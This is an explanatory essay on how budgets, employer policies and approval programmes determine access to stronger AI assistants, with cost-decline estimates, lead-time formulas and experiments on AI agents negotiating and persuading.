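Many people's employers decide how good an assistant they can use at work. When OpenAI launched Astra, it was off by default for large companies and universities, according to *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. An administrator could then enable it for everyone or only for certain roles. Since July 2026, administrators of Claude's Enterprise plan have been able to control which models and effort levels their staff can use, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). So two colleagues with the same salary may have assistants of different quality because one works in research and the other in accounts.

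Companies are also beginning to allocate and control their spending on tokens. OpenAI offers workspace budgets and limits for individual users. In November, Anthropic began letting some large customers label projects with a client or charge code and see how much each project costs. A law firm could use this to see what the assistant costs on each client's case, and perhaps give the largest budget to the client who pays the most. On Anthropic's Team plan, only the more expensive "premium" seats include Fable.

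OpenAI puts the average cost of Codex at about $100 to $200 per developer per month. That is modest, equal to 50 to 100 minutes of a developer's time at the $120 an hour that METR's cost comparison used for software engineers. The same money would buy five to eleven of the $18 Astra jobs in the example above, or two to four at the highest effort. The average developer therefore can't be using Astra at the highest effort for most of the month's work.

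Cheaper models probably do much of the work. A typical Codex task with GPT-6.2 Sol uses 2 to 15 credits, or about 8 to 60 cents. Even at 60 cents each, $200 covers more than 300 tasks. Employers who could afford more may see little reason to pay for a stronger model when a cheaper one passes the same tests.

AI spending also varies enormously between organisations, which averages don't show. OpenClaw's bill for one month was $1.3 million, equal to the average monthly Codex costs of 6,500 to 13,000 developers. Yet OpenClaw is an open-source project, so the size of an organisation's AI bill is a poor guide to its wealth. The bill depends heavily on whether people use agents as helpers or leave large numbers of them to work on their own.

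An employer or university can also make up for a lack of personal wealth. A junior programmer at a firm that has enabled Astra can run jobs that would be expensive at home, and a student may get the same model through a university. People without such access have to rely on their own subscription. In September 2026, most people still used AI for ordinary chat, whatever their budget. OpenAI counted 35 million people who used Work and Codex to build things each week, out of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

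### What money alone does not open

The companies sell some versions of their models only to customers they have approved. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Those customers belonged to Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic runs with the US government. OpenAI has comparable programmes, Daybreak for cybersecurity and Rosalind for the life sciences.

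The table gives the price of writing a million tokens. The GPT-6 Cyber price is a conversion from credits at 4 cents each.

| Restricted model | Who can use it | Output price | Closest unrestricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Glasswing partners | $50 | Fable 5, $50 |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved cybersecurity users | $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $20 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red customers with a further approval | $100 | GPT-6 Astra, $50 |
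| GPT-6 Rosalind Research | Approved business and enterprise organisations | $75 | GPT-6 Astra, $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra Law | Approved users | $50 | GPT-6 Astra, $50 |

Three of the five cost no more than the ordinary model, and the other two cost one and a half to two times as much. None of these prices would exclude a well-paid professional, but the company selling the model must accept the customer's reason for using it. A salaried analyst at an electricity company might therefore get Mythos while a rich private individual does not.

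Approved users seem to gain little from Mythos outside the restricted subjects. Anthropic reported in June that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the safeguards, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos. In November, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research, and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Someone using Fable to plan a business or prepare a lawsuit would lose almost nothing by not having Mythos. A biologist could lose much more, because Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8.

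Wealth can still help indirectly. The Rosalind programme admits organisations, and a company with money can hire qualified scientists and complete the approval process more easily than a small one. A rich person who wants a security review can pay a firm that already has access. The client gets the results but can't use the model freely, and the firm decides which jobs to accept.

Early access can give approved customers a broader advantage. Anthropic released Mythos Preview, its first model of that class, to Glasswing partners in April 2026, about two months before the public got a comparable model, Fable 5. OpenAI's delay with Astra was much shorter. It offered the model first to Daybreak members and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days", according to 9to5Mac. Axios described early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a status marker in AI circles. For a few days or weeks,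 a relationship with the company gave customers access that even the most expensive subscription didn't.

Governments can also cut off access. Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, and restored them on 1 July. Axios attributed the suspension to US export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries and people, and reported that Fable was offline worldwide. The public lost access to Fable regardless of nationality or budget, and customers had to go back to Opus 4.8 or buy from another company.

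Access to ordinary products can also depend on location. OpenAI launched always-on agents called dots in September but did not offer them to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. A subscriber in Paris paying $500 a month did not get a dot, though Pro subscribers in the United States could get one for less. Anthropic limited its personal finance feature to the United States but included it in the $20 plan.

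The strongest models may not be for sale. OpenAI used an unreleased model for the 722 mathematics manuscripts and an internal one for the Navier–Stokes proof. The company chose the problems and supplied the computation, and its staff could direct the work without paying what a customer would. Anthropic's researchers have a similar advantage with restricted models. The company reported that Mythos 5 sped up parts of its protein designers' work about tenfold, while outside biologists were still waiting for a programme that would let them apply for access.

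People inside a laboratory therefore have access that outsiders can't simply buy, however rich they are. A wealthy person could invest in the company, fund a joint project or hire a former employee, but none of these guarantees access to the newest model. An employee on an ordinary research salary may use it every day. The value of this access depends on how far the internal model is ahead of the models on sale and how long the company waits before selling it.

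## How long a bought advantage lasts

The price of any given level of AI ability falls quickly, so an ordinary budget can soon buy what only a large one can buy today. Meanwhile, the best available results can become more expensive, because developers keep finding ways to use more computation on harder tasks. A wealthy buyer's advantage on any one task may therefore be brief, even if that buyer is always ahead on some other task.

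### How fast a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token at which later models reached the scores of well-known models on six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on the GPQA Diamond science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% for 12 cents per million. On the fitted trend, the price of reaching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold per year. Across all the scores tracked, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls came in the last year of its data and might not continue.

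A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model uses. A model that costs half as much per token but writes four times as much is twice as expensive per answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, allowed for this by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They combined Epoch AI's token counts with prices that Artificial Analysis had published between April 2024 and November 2025. For their main estimate, they left out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, then fitted this equation to the rest:

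log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time

Performance is the benchmark score, rescaled to allow for its limits at 0% and 100%. The key number, β₂, gives the yearly change in cost for a given score.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

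A factor below 1 means costs rose, so the software result, which rests on only 13 data points, can't rule out no fall at all. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the trend as a 5-fold to 10-fold fall each year. They think Epoch AI found faster falls because it didn't count tokens, covered fewer models and included the first years of the market, when prices may have dropped unusually fast. Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain has since given the same range, according to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026).

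The cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. This makes a lasting lead harder to buy, since the top scores are the ones worth paying extra for.

Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such cut among the proprietary models in their data. The price of a given level of ability therefore falls mainly when a new model comes out, and customers have to switch models to benefit.

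Prices within a single tier of the market fall more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, while flagship prices showed almost no downward trend. A buyer who always chooses the flagship gets a better model each year but may not get a lower price.

### What the best result costs

Several list prices fell during 2026. Fable 5, which followed the restricted Claude Mythos Preview in June, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that this was twice the price of Opus 4.8. In November, Anthropic charged $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. The price of rereading a million stored tokens fell further between the two models, from $1 to 20 cents, which matters most to people who run agents.

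OpenAI charged large companies a promotional rate of $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It charged them half as much for GPT-6.1 Sol and kept that price for the next version, GPT-6.2 Sol.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all raised token prices on newer flagship and Flash-tier models, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more to run through the Artificial Analysis index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Flash models are meant to be cheaper.

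Cost per task shows what buyers pay for the best result more clearly than list prices do. The next table covers four models that held the top score in autumn 2026, all measured on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index. A minor revision in November changed some scores by about a point.

| Leading model | When it led | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh) | From 1 September | 50 | $10.85 |
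| GPT-6 Astra (max) | From 3 September | 57 | $6.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | By 27 October | 58 | $10.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | November | 65 | $26.54 |

The cost of the best result fell 42% when Astra arrived, but by November the best result cost more than four times as much as Astra's. Fable 5.2 cost 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 but twice as much per task at max effort, so it must have used about 2.5 times as many tokens per task.

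There was a similar jump in June, when Fable 5 scored 60 on version 4.1 of the index at $3.25 per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The previous leader, Opus 4.8, scored 56 at $1.78, so the best score rose by 4 points and the cost per task by 83%.

Over a longer period, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. They explain that the amount of computation needed grew faster than its price fell. For example, if computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

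### How to estimate the lead time

The lead time is how long it takes until an ordinary budget buys the ability that only a large budget buys now. Suppose an ordinary buyer can spend B on a task and a wealthy one can spend m times as much. If the price of fixed ability falls r-fold each year, the wealthy buyer's result will cost m × B / r^t after t years. The ordinary buyer can afford it once that equals B, which happens when r^t = m. Taking logarithms gives:

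lead time = ln m / ln r

The $500 ChatGPT subscription costs 25 times as much as the $20 one, although most of the extra money buys more usage and faster responses. If someone spent 25 times as much on better answers, and the price of answers of a given quality fell tenfold each year (r = 10), the lead would last ln 25 / ln 10 = 3.22 / 2.30, or about 1.4 years. At r = 50, a little faster than Epoch AI's figure for matching GPT-4's science score, it would last about 0.8 years.

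| Wealthy buyer spends | Lead at r = 5 | Lead at r = 10 | Lead at r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times as much | 1.0 years | 0.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 25 times | 2.0 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |

Extra money lengthens the lead slowly. A person who spends 25 times the ordinary buyer's budget would have to spend 625 times that budget to double the lead. The lead depends more on how fast prices fall, which nobody knows precisely. Across the 90% interval for GPQA, 25 times the budget would buy a lead of 1.3 to 3.6 years. At the 1.7-fold rate for the easiest scores, the lead would last six years, though few people would pay much for a lead at that level.

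Some leads in 2026 were much shorter than the formula suggests. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*). Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched its score of 57 for about 15% of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). At r = 10, a fall of that size should have taken almost ten months. Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that every one of Astra's effort settings was on the frontier of score against cost, so the model wasn't simply overpriced at launch.

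Fable 5 lost most of its lead even sooner. About five weeks after its launch, GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of it and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 within three, at roughly a third of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In early September, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59 at $0.58 per task (Artificial Analysis, *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash*, 2026), while Fable 5 scored 62 at $3.14.

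These are among the fastest cases, so they can't establish a new average. Prices fall in jumps, so a buyer may see a large drop one month and none for the next six. Models with equal overall scores can also differ in ways that matter to a particular user. On a separate coding index, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor, mainly because it was more likely to leave out key facts when answering software questions.

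### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the wealthy buyer can buy the better result today. If a company keeps a model to itself for six months and then sells it at 25 times an ordinary budget, wealthy outsiders wait six months. Ordinary buyers wait about 1.9 years at r = 10, which is those six months plus the 1.4 years the formula gives. Until the model goes on sale, only the company's staff and chosen partners have the lead.

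The formula gives the time until an ordinary buyer can match one particular result, but by then the wealthy buyer can afford a better one. If both budgets stay the same and prices fall at the same rate for every level of ability, the ordinary buyer in the example above is always 1.4 years behind.

A wealthier buyer's lead in scores can last even as prices fall. Suppose a tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points to a score, whatever the starting budget. If prices fall tenfold, a richer and a poorer buyer each gain 20 points without changing their budgets, so the gap between them stays the same until the richer buyer nears the maximum score.

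The lead grows if the cost of the best result rises and the wealthy buyer keeps paying for it. If that cost grows g-fold a year while the price of a given result falls r-fold, buyers on an ordinary budget wait ln g / ln r years longer for each year's best result than for the previous year's. Gundlach and colleagues' range for g is 3 to 18. At r = 10, the wait lengthens each year by almost six months at the low end of that range and by about 15 months at the high end.

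Such growth can't last long. At 18-fold a year, a record result that costs $1 now would be followed in five years by one that costs $1.9 million. Even very rich buyers would eventually stop paying for every new record, and m would stop growing.

For many tasks, paying for a better model already gives no lead. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks are not worth the price of Fable 5.2, let alone a future Fable 7. Its benchmark therefore leaves out fields such as government and real estate and concentrates on those where the best models are most valuable, including chip design, biology, law and quantitative trading. A bought lead is most likely to matter in those fields.

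### What shortens the lead

Open-weight models shorten the lead because any company with the hardware can sell the same model, so no seller can charge much more than the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, the cost of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they attribute a roughly 3-fold yearly fall to better methods.

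On the mathematics test, costs fell 11.7-fold a year when proprietary models were included. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the companies behind those models were also accepting lower profit margins as competition increased. That part of the fall can't continue indefinitely, because margins can shrink only so far.

Open-weight models can be much cheaper if a buyer accepts a somewhat lower score. Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro on an index of strategy and operations tasks but cost more than 100 times as much per task ($3.48 versus 3 cents), according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*.

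How far open-weight models trail depends heavily on the test. Gundlach and colleagues put the usual lag at a few months to a year. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. On version 5, which has harder tests, the gap was 12 points, and the developer of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had not yet published its weights. The best downloadable models scored 32, compared with 58 for Opus 5.5 and 36 for Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5.

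The difference was largest in research work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra completed 63% of tasks, and the best open-weight model completed 13%. One possible reason for the wider gap is that 60% of version 5 uses private questions or answers, which developers can't train on. Open-weight models may have been further behind on unfamiliar work than they appeared on the older tests.

Distilling a large model into a small one makes abilities that required expensive reasoning cheaper to use. Suppose a developer pays $10 for long reasoning on each of a million hard problems, keeps the correct solutions and trains a smaller model on them. The reasoning costs $10 million, or one cent per question if the smaller model later answers a billion questions. The smaller model won't solve everything the larger one did, but it may solve many similar problems with far less reasoning.

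Companies can distil their own models freely but may try to stop rivals from distilling them. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, cover queries related to distillation as well as cybersecurity and biology. The law could also affect how quickly rivals catch up. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that an industry letter supporting open-weight models asked policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unlawful extraction of a model.

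Once somebody has paid for an answer, other people can sometimes use it without repeating the computation. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes proof, and anyone can now read it or build on it. A company can store its answer to a common question and give it to the next customer, or use an old solution as the starting point for a similar problem. Reuse helps least with private problems, such as a firm's negotiating strategy, because the buyer keeps the answer and few other people need the same one.

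Knowledge of how to get a result cheaply can spread in the same way. The Decoder suggests using a leading model to find out whether AI can do a task at all, then looking for the cheapest model that can. The first buyer to automate a kind of contract review might pay for months of trials, while later buyers could copy the method that worked and run it on a cheaper model. An expensive model can also plan a job and leave most of the steps to cheaper ones.

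### What prolongs it

A shortage of chips can stop lower costs from reaching customers. Anthropic, for example, originally planned to leave Fable 5 out of its subscriptions until it had enough capacity. A seller short of chips has little reason to cut prices, since it can already sell everything it can produce. If the cost of providing a given level of ability falls tenfold in a year but the price falls only threefold, a buyer with 25 times the ordinary budget stays ahead for 2.9 years instead of 1.4.

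Restrictions make approved users' advantage last longer in a few subjects. In most Claude applications, Fable 5.2's safeguards send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to Opus 5. Ordinary customers therefore get answers to these questions from older models, even as prices fall.

Anthropic has made its safeguards more precise over time. Fable 5.1 was due to interrupt 85% fewer medical and biology questions than before, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Such a change can immediately end the advantage that approved users have over other people with harmless questions.

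A firm can keep the benefits of a better assistant after its competitors get the same one. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and a better assistant helps one grow by 20% a year while the other grows by 10%. After 1.4 years, the first firm is about 13% larger. If both then have the same assistant and grow at the same rate, it stays 13% larger. It may also spend some of its extra income on computation, which raises m and buys it another lead.

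### Whether large budgets stop mattering

Some researchers expect the advantage of large budgets to shrink in the long run. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's research brief *AI* (2026) summarises *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a working paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson. The paper compares two developers that start with the same training budget and benefit equally from better hardware and methods. The leading developer's budget grows 3.6-fold a year, while the "meek" one always spends $1,000.

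The comparison uses loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In simplified form, loss depends on the effective computation C used in training:

loss = E + A × C^(−γ)

E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and A and γ are positive constants. Each tenfold increase in C removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable loss, so each absolute improvement is smaller than the last.

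According to the brief, better methods double effective computation every eight months, and better hardware doubles it about every two years. The meek developer, whose budget is fixed, therefore has about 4 times as much effective computation each year as the year before. The leader has 14.4 times as much as the year before because its budget also grows. If γ is 0.15 and both models start with an avoidable loss of 1, the gap between them grows to 0.24 after about three and a half years, then shrinks to 0.11 after ten years and to less than 0.02 after twenty.

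The gap in useful work may not shrink even when the gap in loss does. In the same calculation, the leader's avoidable loss falls from about half the meek model's after three and a half years to 15% of it after ten. Suppose error rates on a long task follow the ten-year ratio, so that the meek model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and the leader on 0.15%. The meek model would then finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time, and the leader 86% of the time.

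Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also name cases where their argument may not apply. In competitive games, a small difference in ability can have a large effect on who wins. Models trained on synthetic data may learn skills that people don't have, so a measure of how well they imitate human text would miss those skills.

The three researchers conclude that spending on inference also has diminishing returns, at least under current conditions. They point to commercial models with fixed inference budgets, whose abilities have converged quickly, but call this evidence sparse. On any single problem, buyers' success rates must converge if the ordinary buyer can eventually solve it, because nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time.

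The formula for repeated tries shows why the argument works for one problem and why the gap can reappear on another. In the table, the wealthy buyer can afford 25 times as many tries, the tries are independent, and both buyers can recognise a correct answer. A single try solves the easier problem 5% of the time and the harder one 0.05% of the time.

| Tries an ordinary budget buys | Easier problem: ordinary buyer | Easier problem: wealthy buyer | Harder problem: ordinary buyer | Harder problem: wealthy buyer |
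|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% | 0.05% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 40% | almost 100% | 0.5% | 12% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% | 5% | 71% |

When tries become 100 times cheaper, the wealthy buyer's advantage falls from 67 percentage points to less than one on the easier problem, but grows from about one point to 66 on the harder one. As prices keep falling, the ordinary buyer catches up on each problem in turn, but the wealthy buyer keeps an advantage as long as there are harder problems worth solving.

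Benchmark results are also mixed. *The Price of Progress*, which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also co-wrote, found that GPQA scores improved about half as fast when cost was held constant, and that progress had levelled off for models below a fixed cost. Spending limits made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests. The paper warns that if the best results keep getting more expensive, access to them could become concentrated among people and organisations with large budgets.

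The *Meek Models* argument therefore applies to inference when a person's needs stay the same. Someone who wants help with an ordinary tax return will soon get almost nothing extra from a larger budget, but a drug company that moves on to harder targets as soon as the old ones become cheap to work on could benefit from one for much longer.

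## What happens when a stronger assistant faces a weaker one

Some benefits of a better assistant don't depend on what anyone else has. A patient whose assistant finds the right diagnosis recovers just as well if the neighbours have the same assistant. Other benefits are positional, meaning they come only from having a better assistant than a rival. When two people bargain over a used car, the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves, and if both get better assistants, the price may not change.

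Many activities combine shared gains with gains at someone else's expense. In a lawsuit, an assistant can help both sides by finding a settlement they prefer to a trial, or help its client at the other side's expense by writing a more convincing brief. A better job application improves one candidate's ranking by lowering another's. A trader's forecast earns money only until other traders act on it.

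### How much a small edge matters

A simple formula for contests gives the chance that one side wins:

chance of winning = a^s / (a^s + b^s)

Here a and b are the quality of the two sides' work, and s is how strongly quality affects the outcome. When s = 0, each side has an equal chance of winning, and when s is high, the better side nearly always wins.

| Stronger side's edge in quality | s = 1 | s = 5 | s = 20 |
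|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 56% | 73% |
| 20% | 55% | 71% | 97% |
| 100% | 67% | 97% | almost 100% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters, so doubling the quality of both sides leaves each side's chance of winning unchanged. With more than two rivals, each one adds a term to the denominator. If 100 people apply for a job and one application is 20% better than the rest, its chance at s = 5 rises from 1% to about 2.5%. If everyone then buys the same assistant, that chance falls back to 1%.

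Board games are close to pure contests, and extra computation has long decided who wins them. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the Go program AlphaGo could not have beaten the best human players without its test-time compute. The textbook also cites a finding that, in some board games, increasing test-time compute 15-fold improves play as much as increasing training tenfold. By Ord's rule of thumb, language models would need about 27 times as much test-time compute to match a tenfold increase in training.

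Ordinary bargaining has no agreed value of s, and a model's benchmark score may be a poor measure of a or b. Measuring how much a better assistant is worth therefore requires testing stronger assistants against weaker ones.

### Project Deal

The most realistic test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market for second-hand goods in the company's San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

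Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the markets differed, or which one would count, until they had completed a survey. The one that counted was an all-Opus market. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

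The table shows how much difference Opus made. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
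| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so a couple of dollars was a substantial share of a typical deal. In one case, a seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That $5.55 gap probably exaggerates the harm of buying through a weaker assistant, because the two groups of deals involved different goods. For the same item, the estimated difference was $2.45.

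In this market, using a better model helped more than telling a weaker one to bargain hard, which had no significant effect. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Their agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less.

The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade cheap goods with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Anthropic also warns that the price effects may be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, since the completed deals were not a random sample. For a buyer of test-time compute, the main limitation is that Opus and Haiku are different models, so the experiment shows the value of a better model rather than of a higher effort setting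 on the same one.

### When the stronger model doesn't get the better deal

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which nine models bargained over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Compared with deals in which the strong model DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, buyers with one of three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. The sellers' profits fell by a larger percentage, because the cost of the goods stayed the same.

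Weak agents also made plain mistakes. As a buyer, the small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget at an overall rate of 11.8%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. But buyer agents tended to bargain less when they had a larger budget, and the average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. Some agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the list price. A rich user might therefore gain more by setting a low spending limit than by buying a better agent.

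More recent work makes the link between strength and price less certain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over quantity and payment between a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product and a seller who didn't. The weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Better models also created more total value.

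Who got that value depended more on which company had made the model. Alibaba's Qwen flagship was highly capable, but as a seller against other companies' flagships it kept only 27% of the gains from trade, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. Within one company's range, the stronger model did better. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. The Project Deal result may therefore hold among Claude models without showing that the most capable model on the market always wins.

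Other experiments found similar exceptions. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between a model's size and its bargaining performance. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, often captured all the available gains as a seller.

One reason may be that models don't act on the information they have. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents the other side's preferences. The agents understood this information and referred to it early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. They often offered the other side something it valued without asking for enough in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement.

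### When only the computation differs

Few experiments give one side more test-time compute while holding everything else constant. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In one of its games, a seller's item costs 43 to produce and the buyer can pay up to 63, so they bargain repeatedly over a surplus of 20. Before each move, the agent with extra compute drafts several strategies, tests each against a simulated opponent based on earlier rounds, and chooses the one that earns the most in simulation.

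Considering several strategies usually raised the agent's reward, but the gains soon levelled off. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, considering four strategies took about 11 times as many tokens as ordinary play, and the average gain was nearly three times as large as with two strategies. Considering ten took about 29 times as many tokens as ordinary play but earned hardly any more than considering four. The margins of error were wide, and for Claude they were about as large as the gains.

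Turning on the model's ordinary reasoning was much less dependable than using a harness that simulates the opponent. It helped Qwen as a seller but not as a buyer, and gave Claude no clear benefit in either role. A user who pays for a higher effort setting may therefore gain less than one who spends the same amount on such a harness.

Liang and Xu also varied only the reasoning effort of GPT-5.2, apparently giving both sides the same setting. When effort was raised from low to high, the average negotiation shortened from 2.95 rounds to 2.53. The buyer's share fell from 41.4% to 36.5%, but that could have been chance. The test covers the case where both sides pay for more reasoning, so it doesn't measure what one side would gain by paying for it alone.

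In some contests, anyone can calculate the best move. In an auction where the winner pays their own bid, the expected profit is the difference between the item's value and the bid, multiplied by the chance of winning. For an item worth $100, a $60 bid with a 50% chance of winning has an expected profit of $20, while an $80 bid with a 70% chance has an expected profit of $14. In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) gave small open-weight models lists of such bids and varied how long the models could reason.

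Reasoning brought almost no benefit below 256 tokens. When five of the models could stop on their own within 4,096 tokens, they closed 91% to 100% of the gap between answering without reasoning and using an exact calculator. For four of them, the extra reasoning cost about half a cent to a cent per decision. The calculator's answer was the best possible, so a richer bidder could not buy a better one. But the rivals' prices were fixed in advance. In a live auction, rivals can respond by changing their bids, which changes the best bid.

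More reasoning can even leave a player worse off. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) shows that having more strategies available helps someone who decides alone, but doesn't guarantee a better result against another player. For example, a seller whose simple program can't go below $50 may get $50 from a buyer who knows this. If the seller used a more flexible program that could consider lower offers, the buyer would have a reason to offer less.

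### Persuasion

Lawsuits, elections and fundraising campaigns often depend on persuading a third party. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, showing what happens when one side has a strong assistant and the other has only a skilled person.

Talking with AI about a British political issue raised people's agreement with the persuader's assigned position by 4.6 percentage points more than talking with an elite debater. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. Later coaching from the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3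 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

This kind of advantage is cheap. Six or seven replies of that length come to about 2,500 tokens, or 13 cents at GPT-6 Astra's output price, not counting any reasoning. Money would matter more for reaching many people, since a richer campaign can pay for a million conversations and a poorer one for a thousand. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, so a campaign might have to pay for repeated conversations.

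The experiments did not test a strong AI and a weaker one competing to persuade the same audience. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that if only some campaigns have the best systems, those systems could outweigh an opponent's stronger case or better human advocates. If every campaign has them, influence may instead shift to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

### Whether the losing side can notice

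People in Project Deal mostly couldn't tell that a weaker model had cost them money. On a fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. They had seen the results of all four markets side by side, which a real customer never would.

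A buyer can learn little about an assistant from a single deal because prices vary for many other reasons. Suppose prices for similar goods typically vary by $10 around their average (one standard deviation), and a buyer with a weaker assistant pays $2.45 more per deal. The buyer would need about 130 deals with each assistant before the difference was twice its margin of error (the standard error). A retailer that makes thousands of purchases could run that test in a day, but someone who buys a car every eight years would not make enough purchases to run it.

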